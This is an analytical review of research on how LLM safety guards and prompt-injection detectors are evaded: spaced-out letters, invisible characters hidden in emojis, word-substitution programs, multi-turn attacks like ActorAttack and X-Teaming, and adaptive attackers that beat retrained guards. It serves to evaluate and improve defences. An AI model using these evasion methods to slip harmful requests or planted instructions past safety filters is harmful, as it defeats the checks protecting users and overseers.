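Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives the tokens' numbers instead of letters. The vocabulary comes from ordinary text, so a common word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into several short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts a 613-character text into 128 tokens. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the text takes 294 tokens.

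Spacing out a word has a similar effect, because each letter tends to become its own token. A guard that has learned to associate certain words with attacks no longer receives those words. It could learn to recognise them from sequences of letters, but only if its training data contained enough of those sequences.

Large models can often read broken-up text without special training. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school-level maths problems with every character as a separate token. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% in normal form. A version with 0.6 billion parameters dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%, and Prompt Guard's main network is about a seventh of that size. This is consistent with a small guard having more trouble with broken-up text than the chatbot it protects,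 though solving maths problems isn't the same as spotting attacks.

Inserting characters makes text harder for a model to understand than just splitting it does. When Zhuo and colleagues put an invisible character after every visible one, the share of problems DeepSeek-Reasoner solved fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Some chatbots would therefore fail to understand a prompt disguised this way, so it would be useless as an attack on them.

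The 99.8% success rate is how often spaced-out requests got past the guard. Robust Intelligence did not measure how often a chatbot behind the guard then complied. A chatbot with its own safety training could still refuse many of these requests. According to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, ChatGPT and Claude both understood a spaced-out request but refused it.

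### The perfect score before the attack

The 450 prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse them. Most aren't prompt injections in the usual sense, since they don't try to override any instructions. SC Media divides them into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, which are presumably Prompt Guard's own labels. If so, a developer who followed Meta's advice and used only the jailbreak label on users' messages would have blocked only 17 of the 450 prompts (4%), even without the letters spaced out.

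Prompt Guard probably got a perfect score because its injection label was broad. A harmful request to a chatbot is an instruction to a language model, but so is a request for a recipe. Robust Intelligence reported no test on harmless prompts, so we can't tell from its baseline whether the guard recognised harm or flagged almost everything. Li and Liu's false-alarm results suggest that it flagged almost everything.

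The attack is still real, because the guard stopped flagging the prompts once their letters were spaced out, whatever had caused it to flag them before. But the fall from 100% to 0.2% makes the original guard look better than it was.

### Did the unchanged embeddings cause the failure?

The embedding comparison led Robust Intelligence to the attack, but it doesn't prove why the attack worked. Fine-tuning mostly changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the training text. If letters rarely appeared alone, their embeddings would stay nearly the same, and the guard would have little training on spelled-out words. The unchanged embeddings would then be a sign of the missing examples rather than the cause of the failure.

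A guard can also learn without changing its embeddings much, because the layers above them can learn to combine letters into words. The average change over all tokens was less than 0.0003, so the guard probably handled many familiar words well even though their embeddings had barely changed. The embeddings of emojis and special characters had also changed little, but the company reports no attack using those. It removed the punctuation and added the spaces at the same time, so nobody can tell from its results how much each change contributed.

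A direct test would be to freeze the embeddings, train a copy of the guard on spaced-out attacks and harmless texts, and see whether it learns to tell them apart. If it did, the unchanged embeddings could not have been the obstacle.

### Meta's repair

Robust Intelligence reported the problem to Meta before publishing, and Cisco later wrote that Meta had fixed it. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for software that runs the guard, describes an early "hotfix" that leaves the model unchanged. It removes spaces that break up larger tokens before passing the text to the guard. The hotfix protects only systems that run it, so a developer who downloads the original model and feeds it raw text is still exposed.

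In April 2025 Meta released Prompt Guard 2 as part of a set of security tools that *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes. Meta tells developers to move to the new version, but many may not have, since Meta's download record for the old one, *Prompt Guard 86M* (last modified November 2025), lists about 4.5 million downloads.

The change that bears most directly on the attack is in the tokeniser. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, shows that it first deletes every space in the text and converts some unusual characters to standard ones. It then has to work out where the tokens begin and end. Each token in the vocabulary has a probability p(t), and the tokeniser picks the way of cutting up the text, s, with the highest total:

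$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{t \in s} \log p(t)$$

Removing all spaces turns a sentence and its spaced-out copy into the same string, so they produce the same tokens and the guard must give them the same verdict. The original attack also removed punctuation, which this step can't restore, but it does rejoin the letters of each word. The disadvantage is that it also removes real word boundaries. "Now here" and "nowhere" become identical, so the tokeniser may split the text in the wrong place. Chester found individual prompts that the guard still misclassified but the model behind it interpreted correctly, though he gives no overall success rate.

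Meta also expanded the training data. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card, the data includes attacks from red-teaming earlier versions of Prompt Guard. This adversarial augmentation should help with tricks that testers have already found. But Meta's card for the first version described its data in almost the same words, so red-teaming wasn't new and hadn't prevented the original failure. Meta doesn't disclose how many of the new examples came from red-teaming or whether any had spaced-out letters.

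The third change was meant to reduce false alarms. For each text, the guard computes a raw score for "benign", f_b, and one for "malicious", f_m. Researchers combine such scores into a quantity called energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{f_b(x)} + e^{f_m(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the malicious score is 0. With a benign score of 2, the guard gives the text an 88% probability of being harmless, and the energy is about −2.1. With a benign score of 10, the probability is more than 99.99%, and the energy is about −10. Ordinary training keeps pushing the guard from the first case towards the second. Meta discouraged such extreme scores by adding a penalty for strongly negative energy on harmless training texts. The penalty is meant to stop the guard from fitting those texts so closely that it misclassifies unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

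Meta tested the guards on private English data from sources not used in training, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of jailbreaks, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. Meta attributes the improvement to the energy penalty. That may be right, but the training data, tokeniser and labels also changed, and the model card has no results that isolate the effect of any one change. The gain also depends on the kind of attack, since the larger Prompt Guard 2 did much worse in Liu's tests on planted instructions.

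Meta's model card gives no detection rate for spaced-out text either. Repeating the original experiment wouldn't show whether Prompt Guard 2 detects it, because Meta removed the injection label, which it had found "too broad to be useful". The new version flags only explicit attempts to override instructions, whether or not they are harmful, so it should let many SORRY-Bench requests through even without added spaces.

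### Six detectors against twelve changes

Prompt Guard wasn't unusual in having trouble with altered characters. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, applied 12 kinds of character-level change to 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks. The changes included extra spaces, look-alike letters and invisible characters. These were fixed alterations, made without feedback from the detectors. The table shows the average share of attacks that each detector labelled benign, before and after the changes:

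| Detector | Injections, original | Injections, altered | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 13% | 73% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 16% | 20% | not tested | not tested |

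The figures that Hackett and colleagues emphasise for altered attacks include attacks that a detector would have missed anyway. ProtectAI v1 already missed 62% of the original injections, so the changes added about 15 percentage points. For Prompt Guard, the changes account for nearly all of the misses. The comparison is approximate because the percentages for original injections are consistent with a set of 650 prompts, from which the researchers removed 174 before testing the changes.

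This study tested the first version of Prompt Guard. Hackett and colleagues merged its separate injection and jailbreak labels, whereas Prompt Guard 2 has only one attack label. The dates also fit, since Mindgard, where the researchers worked, states in *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) that it reported the results to Meta on March 11, 2025, before the new version existed. The 70% and 73% therefore don't measure Meta's fix. They also have the same problem as the perfect baseline, because the merged labels would have flagged many ordinary requests.

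The most effective change hid the text in invisible characters attached to an emoji and got every attack past every detector tested. Randomly deleting characters was the least effective, with average success rates of 27% for injections and 8% for jailbreaks. The researchers checked that altered prompts still worked but say this needs more rigorous measurement. A prompt altered so heavily that no chatbot can read it would still count as a success in the table.

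They also ran eight programs that replace or misspell the words that most affect a detector's verdict. The programs could query the detectors without limit and, for all but Azure, see their scores. A detector's resistance to character-level changes was a poor guide to its resistance to these alterations. Prompt Guard missed only 3% of the injections altered this way, while ProtectAI v2, the most resistant detector to character-level changes, missed 68%.

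### Normalising text or training on it

Prompt Guard 2 combines two kinds of remedy. Normalisation converts different versions of a text into one standard version before the guard judges it. If N is the normalising step and x′ is an altered copy of x, the guard gives both the same verdict whenever

$$N(x') = N(x)$$

A developer who deletes spaces doesn't need training examples with one, two or ten spaces between letters, because the spacing can't affect the verdict. Adversarial training on text can't guarantee this. Deleting spaces won't help, though, if the guard would have missed the plain version.

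The guarantee covers only changes that the developer has anticipated and can undo. Prompt Guard 2's step should reverse at least two of the twelve changes in Hackett and colleagues' study: extra spaces and wide versions of ordinary letters. It wouldn't turn digits back into letters or restore reversed text. Each rule added to undo another change can damage harmless text, because spaces, digits and unusual characters often carry meaning.

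Training on altered examples can cover changes that no simple rule undoes, such as rewording and translation. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count both as obfuscation in *SoK: PIAtlas*, along with encoding and altered characters. The guard may also learn to handle variations it hasn't seen, though this isn't guaranteed. But the training data has to include altered examples, and Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in only 252 of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from public benchmarks, about 5%. They argue that obfuscation works because detectors and adversarial training mostly cover plain text, while the models behind the detectors can read much more.

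A developer can also treat the text's odd form as a warning. Zychlinski and Kainan calculate the average characters per token and flag text that falls below a threshold, such as 2.69 for Qwen3's tokeniser. Across five ways of encoding about 20,000 English prompts, this separated encoded from ordinary text with at least 99% accuracy. They didn't test spaced-out letters, but those should fall below the threshold too, at one or two characters per token. The filter adds almost no computation because the model has to tokenise the text anyway. However, it doesn't measure harm, so it would flag a student's request for help with a cipher as readily as an attack.

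## Do the gains extend to kinds of attack left out of training?

Prompt Guard's trouble with spaced-out letters is part of a wider problem. When researchers test guards on unfamiliar kinds of attack that aren't tuned to the guard, only part of the benefit of adversarial training carries over. For example, WildGuard missed 3% of a sample of real users' jailbreaks, which resemble its training data, but it missed half of the harmful requests that another attack had split into innocent-looking pieces.

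### A large drop on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. 1,300 prompts came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new ones present a request as academic research or company security work. Each guard judged each prompt once, and Young did not revise prompts that failed.

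The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did best overall, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct. But it got 91.0% right on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The table covers the nine guards for which Young lists both scores. The last two columns are calculated from Young's totals, which allow only a range in the final column.

| Guard | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Drop in points | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
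|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 37–44% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety, 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19–26% |
| Google ShieldGemma, 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82% | 43–50% |
| Google ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 24–32% |
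| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 46–53% |

The drops in accuracy are misleading because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts (about 500 prompts, compared with 10 in the new set). A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This is why the larger Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy even though it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did catch a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set, with recall falling by at least 53 and 39 points respectively.

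The performance of Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard 3 dropped least on the new attacks, and Young suggests they may be better choices where operators expect such attacks. That advice is doubtful, because each flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.2 also answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11% of cases. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught nearly as many of the new attacks as version 3.2 and flagged only 12% of the harmless prompts.

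### Memorised benchmarks or different prompts?

Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, a problem known as benchmark contamination, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a confirmed case, in which a Polish-language guard's training data contained 899 of the 900 items in a public safety benchmark. The developers had added the benchmark's test sets as ordinary training examples. They found the overlap in an audit and stopped using the benchmark as a test. Young reports no such audit for any of the ten guards, although WildGuard's training data is public.

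The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. Most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks that openly try to change how a chatbot behaves, while many of the new ones sound like ordinary professional questions. These could be harder to classify, even for a guard that had been trained on neither set and so could not have memorised the public prompts.

Some of the labels are questionable too. Young wrote the new prompts and reports that experts labelled them with high agreement (a kappa of 0.89), but does not identify the experts. The published examples include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The chemicals question is one of ten "boundary cases", and the error rates imply that Young counted nearly all of them as harmful. A guard that lets such prompts through may be applying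 its own policy correctly.

These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points. But the study can't distinguish the effect of contamination from the effects of unfamiliar framing and disputed labels. Testing guards on new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would help, because a guard that had only memorised the originals should fail on the new ones too.

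A guard's low score can look like a sign of memorisation when the test doesn't match what the guard was built to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, the injection detector that overreacted to the word "ignore", scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this gap as evidence of memorisation, but the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, and the detector looks for attempts to override instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that the detector flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks but 0% of the plain harmful requests in two other collections. It would therefore probably have failed on JailbreakBench regardless of what it had memorised.

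### One guard, several kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues tested the same guards on very different kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each guard let through. It leaves out three programs that revise their prompts during the attack.

| Attack | Llama Guard (first version) | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from real users | 56% | 3% | 1% |
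| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (optimised readable prompts) | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| DrAttack (requests split into pieces) | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| ActorAttack (spread over several messages) | 97% | 76% | 74% |

GCG and AutoDAN each ran 500 rounds of search using the weights of the chatbot, Llama 3 8B. The real users' jailbreaks, the Bengali requests and the ActorAttack prompts came from fixed collections. None of the six attacks used feedback from the guards.

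The first Llama Guard predates WildGuard's training data, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how far the gains extend. WildGuard missed 94% fewer of the real users' jailbreaks than Llama Guard did, 40% fewer of the DrAttack prompts and 16% fewer of the Bengali ones. The guards also differ in their base models and definitions of harm, so adversarial training doesn't account for all of this. Even so, WildGuard did better on every kind of attack tested, and improved most on those closest to its training data. Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard was more uneven. It missed none of the real users' jailbreaks but 99.5% of the ActorAttack prompts.

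Checking the chatbot's responses did not stop ActorAttack. Without a guard, 22.7% of ActorAttack's requests got a clearly harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. WildGuard cut this to 15.0% when it checked prompts and 14.8% when it checked responses. The Bengali requests succeeded only 4.4% of the time on this chatbot, with or without WildGuard checking them, so a guard's high miss rate doesn't always lead to harm. A chatbot with weaker safety training might have answered more of them.

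A guard can also look strong or weak depending on which attack program a tester picks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter guard let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search and 19% of attempts by a program driven by a language model. The genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per goal, compared with only 24 for the other program.

### Leaving out whole collections

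Retraining the same classifier with one kind of data left out is a cleaner test than comparing finished guards, which differ in many ways. Fomin did this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text. The study used simple classifiers that read a chat model's internal signals, so the results may not apply exactly to guards that read text.

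Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. With three other chat models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

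Accuracy varied widely between collections. The classifier caught 91% of the requests in AdvBench when that collection was left out, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Leaving both out lowered average accuracy on them from 71% to 45%, presumably because each had helped the classifier recognise the other. For jailbreaks, leaving out both collections instead of one lowered accuracy by only one more point.

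The gap may exist because the classifiers learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's collection was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Many collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the collection is often enough to determine the label. But Fomin does not claim to have proved that these shortcuts cause the gap, since removing 14 suspected ones barely changed the AUC. Seven standard remedies, including balancing the data and training the classifier to ignore the collection, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

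Some tests of this kind show almost no drop in detection. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. However, all four families had the same narrow goal of making a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. A detector that recognises that goal can catch attacks that pursue it in unfamiliar ways.

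### Why only part of the gain carries over

Training corrects a guard's errors mainly on the tactics in its data. The best evidence is that guards do better the more an attack resembles what they were trained on. WildGuard's results above fit this pattern, as do those of Piet and colleagues' detector, which handled gradual change but not unfamiliar attack programs. DARWIN-Guard improved on attack families held out of its training, though the gains were incomplete.

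New attacks often share features with those seen in training, such as a fictional setting or a recognisable goal, and a guard can use these features to detect them. That would explain the near-perfect result on hidden instructions and why training on either AdvBench or HarmBench improved results on the other. A request spread over several messages has less in common with a role-play prompt, because no single message needs to look harmful.

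A guard may also be unable to read a disguised request, such as one in spaced-out text, even when the chatbot can. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides broader evidence from 33 systems, tested on the researchers' own prompts, which used 13 kinds of disguise, and on other test sets. The best specialised guards did as well as the best general-purpose models on plain harmful requests. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. An earlier study from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that general-purpose models outperformed commercial guards on a wider range of tasks.

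This is consistent with larger models being able to decode more disguises, but doesn't prove that they can. Waibl and colleagues found that more capable models within a family did not reliably catch more disguised prompts. They also didn't check whether the prompts worked on a chatbot, so some of those the guards missed may not have worked as attacks.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence built into the chatbot itself, which adjusts parts of the model's attention and can therefore use the model's own interpretation of the prompt. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when its training also included handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Training on disguised requests may have added little because the model could already interpret them. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases, so part of the defence's success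 may come from a general tendency to refuse.

Sometimes a guard distinguishes unfamiliar attacks from other text but scores them too low to block them. Górski and colleagues found this on a set of jailbreak-style prompts, where their guard still ranked most harmful texts above others but gave them much lower probabilities. Rescaling the scores corrected for the drop. However, because the set contained almost no safe text, thresholds chosen on it made the guard flag every safe input as crime. Choosing thresholds on balanced data fixed this but lowered recall on the jailbreak-style prompts. Two common changes to the training method also improved the guard's performance on familiar data but worsened it on these prompts, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have picked a worse guard for new attacks.

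### Noticing that an attack is new

An operator who can't train for every attack could still try to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the chatbot's internal signals to compare the last ten attack prompts with each known source of attacks. If no single source explains those prompts for three steps in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and the system sends every later prompt for stricter review.

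This monitor detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that uses the whole history of prompts detected 65%. Either version, when added to Prompt Guard 2 or another defence, caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the method requires a stream of attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which is hardest when the guard doesn't recognise them.

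## Do the gains survive an attacker who adapts to the retrained guard?

Judging by published tests, the gains mostly don't survive an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker changes a blocked prompt and tries again, which a test on fixed prompts doesn't capture, even if the prompts are unfamiliar. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the guards they were tested on, often within a few dozen attempts. Guards trained against an attacker that keeps changing may hold up better, but outside researchers have hardly tested them.

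### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking 12 published defences, most with claimed attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some used a model's gradients, some trained an attacking model by trial and error, and some had a language model keep revising its earlier attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

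Four of the 12 were prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. They protected AI agents doing AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and an automated attacker planted instructions in material the agent had to read. After each attempt, the attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score. It could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median counts only the scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

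| Detector | Success of a stock attack | Success of revised attacks | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely stopped the fixed attack, so an adaptive one could not reduce their robustness much. PIGuard is the clearest case of a detector that looked perfect against a fixed attack but failed against an adaptive one. It was also the hardest detector to beat, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it running. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would remain as resistant at an acceptable false positive rate. Liu's later test supports this doubt, since PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo injections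 when set to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

The model behind the detector mattered too. With GPT-5 Mini, the attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. An attack success rate for a guarded system is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same system unguarded.

### What the human attackers added

People found more weaknesses than the program did. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had only one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the program.

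The participants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. They could watch the agent work and see whether it had carried out their instructions. In the one scenario that tested Prompt Guard 2, the detector did not noticeably hinder them. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with it and 9.3% without.

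The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people kept submitting new versions of attacks that already worked. This could have raised the success rate with or without the detector, which makes that rate a poor measure of how much protection a detector adds. The finding that someone succeeded in every scenario is more reliable.

### Chatbots trained on prepared attacks

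Three of the other defences train the chatbot itself on attacks, much as a developer would train a guard. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests, and against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. Meta SecAlign originally reported that AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the program that revised its attempts succeeded 96% of the time.

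The training did have some effect. Nasr and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a retrained version of it. A stock attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original and 5% against the retrained version. Revised attacks succeeded in 100% of scenarios against the original and 96% against the retrained version, but the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. In earlier work at Redwood Research, retraining its injury filter doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure.

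### The argument for attacking inside the loop

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier ones in image recognition, where models trained on weak or ready-made attacks also failed once attackers adapted. They therefore argue that training brings meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

All three retrained chatbots failed once an attacker could adapt to the finished model. This is direct evidence that training on attacks prepared in advance isn't enough to protect language models. It doesn't perfectly isolate the cause, because the developers had made some of the training attacks by optimisation rather than only collecting old ones.

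The evidence that in-loop training works comes from images, where the allowed changes are exactly defined and easier to search than rewrites of a text. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer in-loop training for guards, but it doesn't show that such training will be enough.

One detector in the study had been trained in roughly this way. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model in a simulated game against strong adaptive attacks. The resulting detector gives a model a small secret task alongside the suspicious text and raises an alarm if the model fails to do it. The paper reports that the detector is highly effective as long as the attacker's text contains injected instructions.

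Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against this detector and got past it in every case. They also made the protected model do a task its user had not set, with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attack they publish redefines the model's task instead of adding an obviously separate instruction, so the training game may not have covered this kind of attack. That would fit their argument about the limits of in-loop training, though it is only one detector.

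The study included no in-loop guard that judges harmful requests. DARWIN-Guard appeared nine months later, and the tests comparing its saved versions used the same attacker that had supplied its training data.

### Larger guards and harmful requests

The study's results apply most directly to small prompt-injection detectors. Three of the four detectors were small encoders, and Google keeps the design of the fourth, Model Armor, private. A larger guard might recognise more disguises. A harmful request may also be harder to hide than a planted instruction, which can look like a routine office message.

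Wang and colleagues tested larger guards against three attack programs that revise their prompts based on how the target system responds. TAP and LLM-Fuzzer work on a single prompt, while X-Teaming plans and adjusts a whole conversation. Each program was given 100 harmful goals to pursue against Llama 3 8B, with a guard checking the prompts Llama received. An attack succeeded if it got past the guard and GPT-4o gave Llama's answer the highest score on a five-point harm scale.

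| Guard | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 49% | 91% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 14% | 45% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 17% | 0% | 91% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 0% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner | 3% | 1% | 92% |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all the attacks from two of the programs, so their training did protect against some attackers who could retry. They made no measurable difference against X-Teaming. Having them check the chatbot's responses instead didn't help, as X-Teaming then succeeded on 95% of goals against either guard.

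One likely reason for the split is that TAP and LLM-Fuzzer produce single disguised prompts, which resemble the jailbreaks that both guards trained on. LLM-Fuzzer, for instance, starts from human-written templates. A developer who tested WildGuard only with those two programs could have accurately reported that it resisted adaptive attacks.

Newer guards have not done better against a stronger single-prompt attacker. The attacker Qi and colleagues built beat both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard almost every time.

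### A retrained guard that passed one test and failed the next

The closest published test of retraining is Kanwat (2026), *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. The attacks add text that leads a guard to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request beside it. Kanwat retrained Shieldstral, an open guard with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples made to resemble these attacks and 6,250 other examples. This was adversarial augmentation, because the program that generated the attacks did not adapt as the guard learned.

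The attack success rate on families and wording left out of training fell from 75.0% to 0.8–1.6%, depending on the training run. The false positive rate on ordinary text barely changed, going from 5.9% to 5.2–5.3%. The attack results are much better than DARWIN-Guard's 26% on held-out families, but the attacks here were all variations on one idea.

Kanwat then used a program to search for attacks on the retrained guard, using the guard's score and at most 300 calls per request. The program got 47 of 50 requests past the guard. In 34 of those 47 cases, the best attack used an arrangement of the text that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples. The held-out test did not reveal this gap in the training because every attack in that test used the common arrangement.

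For 26 of the 47 requests, the same kind of search also succeeded by adding only ordinary, harmless text, so some of the remaining weakness was more general. A second version of the guard, which marked the start and end of the untrusted text with tokens that an attacker can't type, let through 34 of the 50.

The results count only requests that the guard flagged in undisguised form, which for the retrained guard was fewer than half of the harmful prompts in Kanwat's test sample. Kanwat measured whether attacks got past the guard but didn't check whether a chatbot would then have answered. But the attacks left the harmful request intact and readable, so a chatbot behind the guard would have received it unchanged.

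### Are the attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, however much effort that took. Real attackers have limited resources, but in practice the attacks needed little of that computing power. Against the four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 21 and 46 queries, and progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Qi and colleagues' attacker averaged fewer than four queries per HarmBench request against Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard.

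The objection is stronger for the best-defended commercial systems. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, describe an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. It took about 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 to beat OpenAI's.

A company can also hide its guard's scores so that attackers can't use them to improve their attacks. Kanwat's results suggest that this helps, but don't establish how much. A search that tried nearly 700 prepared attacks per request, without using the score to improve them, got only 4 of 50 requests past the retrained guard, while a search that did use the score got 47 past. But the second search could also draw on 500 ordinary user prompts that the first lacked, and all of its successful attacks used one, so the prompts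 may explain part of the difference.

Hiding the guard's scores doesn't stop a capable attacker. The contest participants saw no scores and still succeeded in every scenario. Davies and colleagues' attack used only whether the system had flagged each attempt. Hiding scores also doesn't help if the company uses a public guard unchanged, because attackers can run the same guard themselves and see its scores.

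Banning accounts could work well against an attack that triggers hundreds of thousands of flags. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring many interactions together instead of judging each one alone. They developed and ran the GPT-5 attack on accounts exempt from bans, so they did not measure how far an ordinary user would have got, but they think repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. Bans would do much less against an attack that works on the third or fourth attempt, or against someone who practises on a copy of the guard first.

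### Do the prompts that get through still work?

A prompt that passes a guard may no longer be useful to the attacker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TAP got past the first Prompt Guard for 94% of goals but obtained a harmful answer for only 17%. The gap is due more to the chatbot than to the prompts, because TAP succeeded on only 13% of goals even without a guard. There was almost no gap with X-Teaming, which got past WildGuard for 98% of goals and obtained a harmful answer for 96%.

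Qi and colleagues counted only prompts that GPT-4o judged to have kept their harmful intent. When they repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates on HarmBench fell by less than one percentage point for both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. Prompts losing their harmful intent therefore can't explain those success rates, unless both judges make the same mistakes. The researchers did not send the prompts to a chatbot behind the guard, so the share that would have produced a harmful answer is unknown.

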